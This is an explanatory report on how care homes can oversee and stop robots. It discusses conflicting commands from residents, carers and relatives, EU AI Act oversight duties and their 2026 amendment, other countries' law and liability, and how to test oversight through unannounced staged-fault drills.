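One night, a companion robot is watching a resident through its camera when she tells it to leave her bedroom. A carer has told it to stay because she has fallen twice that week, and her daughter, who can see the robot's status on an app, wants it on.

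If the resident has capacity to make this decision, staff must respect her refusal. The carer can offer her a bed sensor instead, and the daughter can try to change her mind. If she lacks capacity, staff in England and Wales must decide what is in her best interests, taking account of her wishes and her daughter's views. The daughter can decide only if she has legal authority over her mother's care, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, and she too must act in her mother's best interests.

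The robot cannot work all this out while the resident is shouting at it, so the home has to choose a rule in advance.

| Rule | What the robot does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The latest command wins | Leaves, then returns when the daughter taps the app | Someone far away can undo what the resident has just said |
| Staff outrank residents | Stays | She cannot get a machine out of her own bedroom, and the carer's order may be hours old |
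| Residents outrank staff | Leaves and stays away | Nobody may notice a fall, and she may be too confused to realise what she has sent away |
| Relatives decide | Stays | The daughter may have no legal authority and may know little about that night |
| Anyone can stop it, but only authorised staff can restart it | Stops monitoring and leaves until a carer restarts it | The resident is unmonitored until a carer comes, and staff may restart it without asking her |

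The last rule is the best starting point, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to put right than a mistaken refusal to stop. In the earlier example of two night carers with four laundry robots, residents waited 14 minutes on average, so this resident might be unmonitored for about a quarter of an hour. That is a real risk for someone who has fallen twice in a week, though no greater than if the home had never bought the robot. The carer should have to see the resident and talk to her before restarting the robot. Her stop command should affect only her own room, because otherwise one annoyed resident could switch off her neighbours' monitoring.

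For a robot that is steadying someone, the rule needs an exception. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, write such rules as a default followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". If several exceptions apply, the last one takes priority. A home could write:

1. If the resident tells the robot to leave or pushes it away, it leaves the room and alerts a carer.
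2. Unless staff have recorded a high risk of falls, in which case it waits outside the open door with its camera off and asks a carer to come within five minutes. If nobody comes, it calls a second carer.
3. Unless it is holding or steadying her, in which case it keeps her supported and calls a carer at once.

Staff, residents and relatives can all read this and argue about it. The order of the lines matters, because a fourth line telling the robot to stay whenever a carer had ordered it to would always override the resident's refusal. De Sanctis and colleagues found that their software followed its rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot. That is encouraging, but a home still has to decide which exception should come last. The second and third lines are also of little use if no carer is free.

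People also disagree about what should come first when a resident refuses a robot's help. All the groups in Zhong and Schmiedel's study accepted that a resident could refuse to go to therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Carers thought safety should come first when a resident who could not judge the danger wanted to walk back alone. Two of the three relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, because they thought residents might otherwise not follow it. The study's 23 participants were giving opinions about a planned service. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and listed conflicts between such groups among the unsettled questions.

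Homes should at least limit how often a robot can repeat a request. A robot never gets tired or embarrassed, so it could remind a resident about therapy ten times in an hour, which is closer to pressure than encouragement. After a second refusal, the robot should leave any further persuasion to a person.

### What a feeding robot shows about autonomy

So far, autonomy has meant an individual's power to decide for herself. On a relational view, people become able to make and carry out their own choices partly through their relationships with others. In a care home, for example, a resident who decides to go into the garden may need someone to dress her and push her wheelchair.

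Vallès-Peris and colleagues used this idea to study Nyam at a Barcelona hospital that specialises in geriatrics and palliative care. Nine patients with severe upper-body mobility problems each ate a snack with the robot on five days, for a total of 45 meals. Three patients controlled it with a button, and three by looking at it and opening their mouths. For the other three, the robot also talked. These differences had no noticeable effect on how the meals went, but with only three patients in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

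The patients had little autonomy by the usual standard of individual choice. The robot could not manage custard or rice pudding, so the first patients had to eat skimmed yogurt. They sometimes waited 20 minutes or more while an engineer calibrated the arm, and had no say over how many people came into the room. They could choose whether to sit up or stay in bed, and could stop eating when they got tired.

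Yet they said that the robot had improved their autonomy and well-being. The researchers attribute much of this to the attention the robot brought, as relatives visited or called and staff came in to look. When the researchers asked an 86-year-old woman whether she wanted to keep using the robot, she said yes, "with all these people". If a home bought a feeding robot so that nobody had to sit with her, she would lose the company, which she seems to have liked best.

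The relational view also helps explain why people who depend on care may not refuse it. A 74-year-old man who needed others to feed, wash and shave him said his concern at meals was that the person feeding him was comfortable. Someone who puts his carers' comfort first may well accept a robot to save them trouble. Staff are more likely to learn what he wants if they offer him another option before he asks.

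Taken too far, the view that autonomy comes from a network of relationships could let a home overrule a resident and claim that the network had supported her. Vallès-Peris and colleagues leave room for this objection, since they accept that relationships can also constrain people. A resident needs support from others and, separately, the power to say no to them.

The study is a poor guide to ordinary care homes. The researchers excluded people with dementia, and they acknowledge that people may respond favourably because they are taking part in a study. An engineer and a nursing assistant were also present at every meal. A patient who wanted to stop could tell either of them, but a resident alone with the same robot would have to refuse in a way it could detect.

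### Refusing a robot when no carer is free

An American nursing home must still provide care, such as help getting out of bed, to a resident who refuses a robot. She has a right to the services in her care plan, and the federal definition of neglect includes failing to provide services she needs to avoid physical harm or distress. But she may have little real choice if refusing means lying in a wet bed for an hour until a carer is free.

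A home therefore has to keep enough staff to care for residents who refuse a robot. If a robot lets one carer do a 15-minute transfer that would otherwise need two carers, each refusal takes 15 minutes of a second carer's time. If four of twenty residents refuse on the same morning, the home needs an extra hour of a carer's time at the busiest part of the day. A home that has cut the second carer's post cannot provide that hour, so it will have to make residents wait or pressure them to accept the robot.

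Homes that cannot fill their staff vacancies may reply that they have no one to send instead of a robot. Some papers reviewed by Leineweber and colleagues argue similarly that a sociable robot is better than isolation when no human company is available. That may well be true, but if a resident accepts a robot because nobody else will come, her acceptance is weak evidence that she wants it. Homes should tell residents before they move in which tasks a person will always do on request, and how long they may have to wait.

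Some residents will prefer a robot. Leineweber and colleagues also found the argument that a robot may intrude on privacy less than a human carer does, because it has no personal interest in what it sees. A man who hates having a young carer take him to the toilet might always choose a robot if it could do the job safely. He should be able to make that choice, and other residents should be able to choose a human carer.

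A home can check whether residents are penalized for refusing a robot by comparing how long they wait for help after accepting one and after refusing one. If help takes five minutes with the robot and forty without, most residents will eventually stop refusing, and staff will not know whether those residents have come to like the robot or have given up asking for a person.

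## What the law requires of makers and care homes

The European Union's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to assign people who can do so. Neither article applies yet, and under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, neither will apply directly to robots that EU law treats as machinery, which probably include most delivery robots. Outside the EU, a care home's duty to be able to stop a robot comes mostly from older rules on work equipment, lifting and medical devices.

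### What makers must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the maker must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

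The law's wording on safe states suits care homes better than a requirement for only a stop button, because a resident may still be in danger after the robot holding her stops.

Article 14 sets no response time and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Makers have to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Makers can build oversight measures into the machine, identify measures for the care home to carry out, or do both. The Act calls the care home the "deployer" because it is the organisation that uses the system. For example, the maker of a lifting robot could fit controls for lowering a resident by hand and state in the instructions that a trained carer must stay at the bedside throughout.

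### What homes must provide

Under Article 26, a home must follow those instructions. If a maker specifies that a carer must be at the bedside, the home has to supply one, so the instructions could in effect set a minimum staffing level. But a maker who wants to sell to short-staffed homes has a reason to write "suitable supervision" instead. Before buying, a home should check whether the instructions give distances, times and numbers of staff.

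The home must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It can still organise its staff as it chooses. If it has reason to think the robot may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the robot and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, keep the robot's logs for at least six months, and inform staff and their representatives before it starts using the robot.

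The list does not include time or attention, so a night carer who is busy behind a closed door could have the competence, training and authority to stop a robot and still be unable to. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes a colleague who is free to take over. No court has decided this, because the article does not apply yet.

The logs may be the most useful part for carers. If they record when a fault began and when somebody pressed the stop button, they could clear a carer who had no chance to prevent an injury.

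### What changed in July 2026

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One depends on the product. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the law must require someone other than the maker to assess the product. The other depends on the use, and covers a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. (This is a different document from Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the rules on stopping.)

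Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, but mostly does not apply to products under Section B. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually known as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B. High-risk AI in machinery is now subject only to the Act's rule on classification, a rule on testing in real conditions, and some closing provisions, which do not include Articles 14 and 26.

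The Commission must now add replacement rules to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14. They must also reflect the Act's Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

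All of those duties fall on makers. The maker of a delivery robot will probably still have to make oversight possible, but the care home will have no duty under the AI Act to provide an overseer, because Article 26 is not on the list.

### Three robots and their dates

| Robot | Main law | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | Not directly. Delegated acts must reflect Article 14 but not Article 26 | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
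| Lifting robot sold as a medical device | Medical Device Regulation | Both, but only if an outside body must assess the robot | 2 August 2028 |
| Companion that recognises emotions from faces or voices | AI Act, Annex III | Both | 2 December 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). From then on, the regulation's requirements for stop controls and remote supervision apply to new delivery robots, whether or not they contain AI.

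The later AI requirements will apply only if the robot's AI is high-risk, which depends partly on whether it is a safety component. Under the amended Act, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar non-safety purposes does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever the maker calls it.

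An AI camera system that looks for feet and stops the robot is therefore a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the very similar example of a vision system that detects people near an industrial robot and slows or stops the robot. Software that decides which floor gets lunch first is not a safety component. A route planner is harder to classify. Its maker may sell it as a way to save time, but a bad route could send the robot down a flight of stairs. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise makers to settle and document such borderline cases early.

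The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new test as narrower. The change may make little practical difference, because the European Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its May draft, before the amendment passed.

The requirement for outside assessment may exclude more robots from the high-risk category. The Machinery Regulation lists machines that need it, including those whose safety systems show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives say the meaning of this phrase has not been settled. It may or may not cover a robot that was trained at the factory to recognise feet and has learned nothing since. If an ordinary laser scanner stops the robot, the robot probably isn't high-risk, and the AI requirements due in 2028 would not affect it.

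Whether a lifting robot is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker states, such as compensating for a disability. Medical devices remain in Section A, so Articles 14 and 26 can apply to them directly.

Under the product route, the rules for high-risk AI apply only if an outside body has to assess the device. Powered patient hoists are normally in class I, the lowest-risk class, which makers assess themselves. If a lifting robot were also in class I, its AI would not be high-risk under this route, even if a failure could make the robot drop somebody. A robot that decides for itself how to lift may well belong in a higher class, but its maker would save time and money by arguing for class I. A home should therefore ask which class the robot is in and why.

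Even for devices in a higher class, new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. It could therefore cut back Article 14 for medical devices, but not Article 26. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to Section B. If that happened, Article 26 would no longer apply directly to care homes for medical devices too.

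The same lifting robot sold without a medical purpose would be classed as machinery. Two homes could then own almost identical robots, but the AI Act would require only one of them to assign a trained overseer.

**The companion.** Annex III of the AI Act lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines class even smartwatch AI as high-risk if it detects feelings while tracking heart rate. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the final guidelines will not be binding either.

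Articles 14 and 26 will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to a companion robot that infers from the sound of a resident's voice that she is sad, but probably not to one that infers it from a transcript of her words. Detecting pain or tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition, because the Commission treats those as physical states. If a companion robot doesn't recognise emotions, its maker and the care home will usually have no duties under these articles, even though it could give a resident dangerous advice about her tablets.

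Moving machinery to Section B should not affect a companion robot that recognises emotions, even if the robot moves on wheels. Amended Article 2(2) removes duties only from AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, and the robot's AI is high-risk because of its use. A home that provides a public service must also assess the robot's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how people will oversee it.

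The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover every setting. A law firm's summary, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, says that a call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice. A care home is both a workplace and a home so, by analogy, a companion robot may read emotions from a resident's face but not from a carer's, unless it does so for medical or safety reasons. The home would have to ask the maker how the robot tells residents from carers.

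Since 2 August 2026, homes have also had to tell people when a system is recognising their emotions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) notes that this duty was not delayed. A resident with dementia may forget a notice she saw at admission, so staff should tell her again when the robot comes in.

### Robots already on sale

The Act's high-risk rules will not cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption applies by type and model, so a maker that sells one companion robot in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. The homes that buy them will have no duties under Article 26.

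A home buying a robot in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale. Frequent updates might end the exemption, since replacing the AI model that interprets residents' faces, for instance, could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include companion robots sold to homes run by a municipality, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Whether other law fills the gap

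A home with a delivery robot still has duties as an employer. The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to provide equipment that workers can use safely, train them adequately, and make sure the equipment has a control that stops it completely and safely. This control must take priority over the start controls. The 1989 framework directive protects a worker who acts against serious and imminent danger. Together, the two directives cover part of what Article 26 would have required.

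Both directives, however, protect workers. A resident benefits when a carer can stop a robot safely, but neither directive requires the home to appoint someone to oversee the robot on her behalf, monitor how it behaves around her, or suspend its use because it frightens her. National care law may require these steps indirectly, through rules on safe care and enough competent staff, which differ from country to country.

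Commentary on the change has focused on makers and workers. EUROGIP explains how a maker will avoid a second assessment for the AI in its machine, but does not discuss what users of the machine must do. The European Trade Union Confederation comes closer to discussing users' duties in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. It insists that effective human oversight must remain possible, and wants responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy a machine rather than pass to the workers beside it.

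A care home can close most of the gap by applying Article 26 to all its robots as a matter of policy. It would then have the same procedure for every robot, and would not have to work out which law covers each one before deciding who should watch it.

### The dispute over simplification

In its memorandum on the proposal, published on the parliamentary platform IPEX, the Commission argues that the high-risk rules were not ready to use because countries were late naming the responsible authorities and assessment bodies, and makers had no agreed technical standards to follow. "This is not about backing down from the rules," said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

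The European Parliament and Council add that two laws covering the same machine could overlap. Without the replacement rules, a maker might have had to show under both laws that its robot reliably detects people and stops for them. They say the replacement rules must give protection consistent with the AI Act.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and organisations including Amnesty International, calls the amendment a rollback of safeguards before they apply. EDRi objects that machinery law was not designed for risks such as opacity, bias, surveillance and weak human oversight. It blames pressure from industry and the German government for the change, and fears that other products will be treated the same way. It also warns that the delay rewards makers for selling systems before the deadline.

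The trade unions dispute the need for the change. They note that the AI Act already let makers combine its requirements with those of other laws, and they worry about a two-year gap before the replacements arrive. There will be a gap, but the AI Act's rules for such products would not have applied until August 2027 anyway, so the new date adds a one-year delay. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI meets the machinery rules. The unions reply that standards can explain legal requirements but not create them.

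The loss may be small for the machine itself. The Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping are already more specific than Article 14, and machines that keep learning must allow people to correct them at all times. The Regulation does less to address automation bias or to help carers understand what a robot's AI can and cannot do, so the content of the delegated acts matters there.

The critics have a stronger case on the duties of users, although they say little about Article 26. Better product rules cannot replace a carer who has the training and authority to step in. The reasons given for simplification also don't justify freeing homes from the duty to provide one, since that duty hardly overlaps with machinery law, which regulates makers and sellers.

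### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and no rule specifically about robots in care homes, but older laws already give British homes duties similar to those in Article 26.

The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 cover almost any machine that staff use at work. Where appropriate, an employer must provide stop controls that staff can easily reach and that safely bring the machine to a safe condition. The employer must also provide an emergency stop unless the hazards and the normal stopping time make one unnecessary. People who use the equipment, and those who supervise or manage its use, need adequate training.

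The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 are more demanding for lifting robots. A competent person must plan each lifting operation, somebody must supervise it appropriately, and equipment that lifts people normally needs a thorough examination every six months. If a person becomes trapped in the carrier (the part that holds her), she must not be in danger and it must be possible to free her. The drafters had lifts, cradles and hoists in mind, so it is uncertain whether a robot's arms count as a carrier. If they do, this rule covers rescuing a resident from a stalled robot more directly than anything in the AI Act.

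In England, the Care Quality Commission can also act against a home under its general rules on safe care. The home must make sure its equipment is safe and staff use it safely, and must have enough competent staff on duty. An inspector could use these rules against a home whose only night carer cannot reach its robots. But the rules don't specify how many staff a home needs per robot or how quickly they must be able to reach one, so much would depend on the inspector's judgment.

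### The United States

American law divides responsibility between the maker and the care home. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a robot only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The agency already treats powered patient lifts as medical devices, so a robot that lifts residents would very probably be one too. A delivery robot or an ordinary companion robot would not.

The FDA's rules also require nursing homes to report to both the FDA and the maker any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. For a serious injury, the home must notify the maker. These reports could reveal that several homes had failed to stop the same robot in time, though only after people had been hurt.

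Federal rules require nursing homes to keep the environment as free of accident hazards as possible and to give residents "adequate supervision" to prevent accidents. The supervision requirement applies to residents rather than robots, but a home would find it hard to argue that it was supervising a resident adequately if nobody could have stopped the robot that knocked her over. The rules also require homes to keep equipment in safe working order, which would include recalibrating a sensor whose readings have drifted.

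States regulate assisted living, and their AI laws mostly concern how AI communicates with people. When generative AI produces a written or spoken message about a patient's health, California requires health facilities, including nursing homes, to label it and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. This rule may well cover a companion robot that reminds a nursing home resident to take her tablets. New York and California also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these laws requires that someone in the building be able to stop a robot, and no federal rule specifically requires it.

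### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets out principles and government plans, but it imposes no penalties on companies and does not require a human to stay in control. Makers can have a robot certified to ISO 13482, but certification is voluntary. The rules most relevant to oversight are the conditions a home must meet to use fewer staff, such as checking equipment and always keeping at least one person on duty at night. A fully staffed home can run a robot without meeting these conditions.

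South Korea comes closest to the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes some uses in healthcare and medical devices. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A lifting robot sold as a medical device could qualify as high-impact, but a laundry robot probably would not. The duty falls on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A care home that has only bought a robot may count as a user instead, which would leave a gap similar to the one for machinery in Europe.

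China does not appear to have a specific rule on who must supervise or stop a robot in a care home. The most relevant rules concern AI companions. Draft rules that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide or self-harm, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is an override, but the person would work for the company behind the service and might be hundreds of kilometres from the resident.

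### Who pays when a robot injures a resident

Liability law applies after an injury, but it influences what makers and homes do beforehand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured resident has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

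A court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the needs of the people the robot was meant for. A bumper that would only bruise a healthy adult could be defective on a robot sold for use among people with fragile bones. A maker that sells to care homes will also find it hard to argue that an injured resident should have moved out of the robot's way.

Under the directive, if a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the resident. For example, if a robot failed to detect a resident's foot, the maker cannot pay her less because a carer was slow to press the button. The maker may still be able to recover part of the money from the home under national law.

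Claims against the home itself usually depend on whether it took reasonable care, or on its contract with the resident. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a proposal for common rules on such claims involving AI, so the details vary by country.

In the case of the delivery robot with the drifting sensor, the home is likely to bear much of the cost if the maker's instructions said to recalibrate the sensor every month and the home never did. If the instructions did not mention calibration, the maker is in a much weaker position. If the maker required a supervisor within reach at night and the home put that supervisor on another floor, the rota would show that the home knew of the requirement and did not meet it. The home may therefore be worse off in court if it names a supervisor who cannot reach the robot than if it keeps the robot switched off until morning.

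## How a care home can test whether its oversight works

A care home can test whether its supervisors could stop a robot in time by staging a harmless, unannounced fault and watching what staff do. This lets the home find out earlier than it would from a court, which will examine its rota only after someone has been hurt.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist asks whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. This takes little time or expertise, but a home could pass and still have nobody near the robot at night. A test shows whether people detect problems and step in, but it takes more time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. One option the paper suggests is to use a checklist first and add a test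 where the answers leave doubt. In a care home, that would usually mean testing oversight at night, at weekends and of any robot that holds people.

Asking staff how well they would catch a robot's mistakes is a poor substitute for testing them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. They were often highly confident while missing those mistakes. Programming is very different from care work, but carers may be just as poor at judging what they would miss.

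### Staging a fault

No care home appears to have published results from staged robot faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on overseeing AI is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, so that research is not much help either. The closest models are hospital emergency drills.

Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues (2022), in *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, staged 36 cardiac arrests on Danish hospital wards, using a mannequin in a patient's bed. Only the nurse manager knew in advance. The drills took place during the day and in the evening until midnight, on weekdays and weekends. Ward staff typically recognised the arrest within 37 seconds but took another 144 seconds to call the cardiac arrest team. Afterwards, some said they had assumed a colleague had already called. Carers who can all see a faulty robot might make the same assumption.

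Drills also reveal problems unrelated to how alert staff are. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes a maternity team that resuscitated well but could not find a scalpel quickly, because the hospital had no standard place for one. A care home might similarly discover that the lever for releasing its robot's brakes is in a locked office.

Some evidence suggests that performance in drills reflects performance in real emergencies. Ruangsomboon, Surabenjawongse and colleagues (2023), in *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation*, compared drill scores with the outcomes of real cardiac arrests at a Bangkok hospital. Each extra point on a ten-point scale was associated with about 32% higher odds of restarting a patient's heart. The researchers treated the drills as a way to evaluate units, not to train them, and the hospital gave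 extra training to units that failed. It held drills only in office hours, though 30% of the real arrests happened on the night shift.

Night drills matter because emergency care is worse at night. *Using an audiovisual feedback device improves cardiopulmonary resuscitation performance* notes that patients whose hearts stop in hospital are less likely to survive if it happens at night or at a weekend. American fire rules for health care buildings already require drills at unexpected times, at least quarterly on each shift, according to the State of Michigan's *Fire Drill Matrix*. American nursing homes must also run wider emergency tests that include unannounced drills (McKnight's Long-Term Care News, 2021). They could add a robot fault to one of these tests.

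The table lists four faults that a home could stage. The time limits are examples, and each home would need to set its own based on how quickly each fault could cause harm.

| Staged fault | What staff should do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot parks across a fire door and ignores commands | Release its brakes and push it clear | 5 min |
| A companion robot tells a colleague posing as a resident to take tablets she has already had | Stop her and correct the schedule | 5 min |
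| A monitor shows a pretend resident in bed while a dummy lies on the floor | Go in and find the dummy | 1 hour |
| A lifting robot stalls with a weighted dummy between bed and wheelchair | Keep the dummy supported, then lower it or finish the move | 1 min |

The list leaves out the drifting foot sensor because staff could not react in time. The home should test the robot for that fault instead of testing the staff's response.

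Drills should not put real residents at risk or switch off their monitoring. The Minnesota Department of Health suggests that staff pose as residents in fire drills, which would also work for robot drills. A second person should hold a remote stop, and an extra carer should be ready to answer residents' calls. Staff should know that drills will happen, but not when.

A home will be tempted to cancel drills on its most difficult shifts. Stærk and colleagues cancelled 30 of their drills, including 12 because of acutely ill patients and 7 because the ward lacked capacity. Staff on these shifts would probably have been among the slowest to respond. A home should record cancelled drills and run them later on similarly busy shifts, with extra staff who look after residents but don't help with the fault.

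### What to record

For each drill, an observer should note whether anyone noticed the fault, how long the override took, whether it was the right one, and whether staff then did the robot's job by hand. The observer should also write down how many carers were on duty and where they were.

An override that comes after the time limit counts as a failure, even if the average response time is good. Speed and judgement need separate scores, because a carer who hits the emergency stop within two seconds has still made the wrong choice if it leaves the dummy hanging in the robot's locked arms. It is easy to forget to check whether the robot's task still gets done. If staff push a broken meal robot aside and nobody delivers the trays, residents miss lunch.

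When a drill fails, the home has to find out why. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list what an overseer needs in order to monitor and intervene, and their list works well as a set of questions:

- Was the right information available?
- Did she notice it?
- Did she interpret it correctly?
- Was she able to act, with the skill and authority to do so?
- Was the intervention practical at that moment?

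If a carer was behind a closed door and never heard the alarm, she fails on the first question, and more training would not help her. If she heard it but could not leave a resident, the answer to the last question is no, and the home needs another carer or fewer robots.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A single home has too few serious injuries to measure that reduction, so it has to use drills as an indirect measure.

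### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of a robot's trips in which staff step in. A low rate may mean the robot rarely goes wrong, or that staff rarely notice when it does. The home can tell these apart by staging a known number of faults and counting how many the staff notice.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Home A | Home B |
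|---|---|---|
| Robot trips in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides by staff | 3 | 3 |
| Staged faults that staff caught in time | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Estimated real faults | About 3 | 20 |
| Estimated real faults that staff missed | Fewer than 1 | 17 |

Both homes have an override rate of 0.3%, but staff in Home B caught only 15% of the staged faults. If they catch real faults at the same rate, their three overrides imply 20 real faults (3 ÷ 0.15). Home A has a good robot and attentive staff, while Home B has a bad robot and staff who miss most of its faults.

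This estimate assumes that every override was a response to a real fault and that staged faults are as easy to notice as real ones. It is also very rough, because catching 3 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 38%, so Home B's robot may have had as few as 8 faults or more than 90. The comparison between the homes is much more reliable, since catching 18 of 20 is consistent with a true rate of 68% to 99%, well above Home B's range.

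A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. If staff stopped the robot every time it passed, they would catch every fault but also prevent it from delivering meals. The home should therefore count needless stops as well, without blaming staff for them.

### What ten successes in ten drills show

Suppose staff catch the fault in all ten of a home's drills. That is encouraging, but a team that catches only 80% of faults has about an 11% chance of the same result. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten rule out only catch rates below about 74%, so staff could still be missing one fault in four. The home would need 29 successes out of 29 to rule out rates below 90%, and 59 out of 59 to rule out rates below 95%.

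A home that holds drills as often as the American fire rules require will have only four results from its night shift after a year. Even if staff catch the fault in all four drills, they could still be missing half of all faults.

Failed drills are more informative than passed ones. If night staff caught 95% of faults, they would fail two or more out of four drills only about 1.4% of the time. A home with two failures in four should change something without waiting for more data.

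These calculations treat each drill as independent and equally difficult, which is not quite true, because staff may be more alert after a recent drill. Homes with the same robots, similar buildings and similar staffing could get more precise estimates by pooling their results.

Airports get far more data by adding tests to ordinary work. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer spots them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who did well on them were also better at catching people the airport sent through with real prohibited items to test them.

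About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. The paper recommends at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for individuals, which would take about 170 tests by the formula it uses. A carer who did one drill a month would need 14 years to reach that number, so a home cannot use drills to rank its carers fairly. It should use them to judge its staffing, alarms and training.

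As airports do, a monitoring system could occasionally show a test image, which a carer could clear with one tap. Tests that require walking to a bedroom should stay rare, because they take time away from residents and add to alarm fatigue.

### Tying the robot's tasks to the staff present

If two carers can get the dummy down in time but one carer alone cannot, the home needs at least two carers to run the lifting robot. It can then write operating limits that apply automatically when staffing drops. The table is an invented example for one floor at night.

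| Carers on the floor | Lifting robot | Delivery robots | Bedroom monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Runs with two carers in the room | Normal speed | On |
| Two | Runs with both carers in the room, once the delivery robots have parked | Half speed | On |
| One | Suspended | Parked | On, with alerts also going to a colleague on call |

The lifting robot should be used only by two trained carers who have practised the override. A busy carer may forget this rule, so the robot should not start until both have signed in.

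Fire drills offer a precedent. According to Clearview Township, Ontario, the province's fire code requires care homes to hold a yearly drill that simulates their lowest staffing level, to confirm that they have enough staff to carry out the fire safety plan. Staff numbers matter greatly in an evacuation. When researchers watched nine fire drills at six Canadian care and retirement homes, 72% of the residents they recorded needed full assistance throughout.

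Managers can fairly object that these limits withdraw help when staff are most stretched. If one of two night carers calls in sick, the other also loses the lifting robot and the laundry deliveries. The UK National Fire Chiefs Council's *Care Homes Staffing and Evacuation Guidance* (2021) acknowledges that homes may sometimes fall below the staffing their evacuation plans need despite their best efforts. A strict rule could punish a home for a shortage it cannot prevent.

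The objection is weak for delivery robots, because they also need help from staff. In the earlier example of two carers and forty residents, parking all four laundry robots would cut residents' average wait from 14 minutes to 6. The laundry can wait until morning, and the monitors would stay on.

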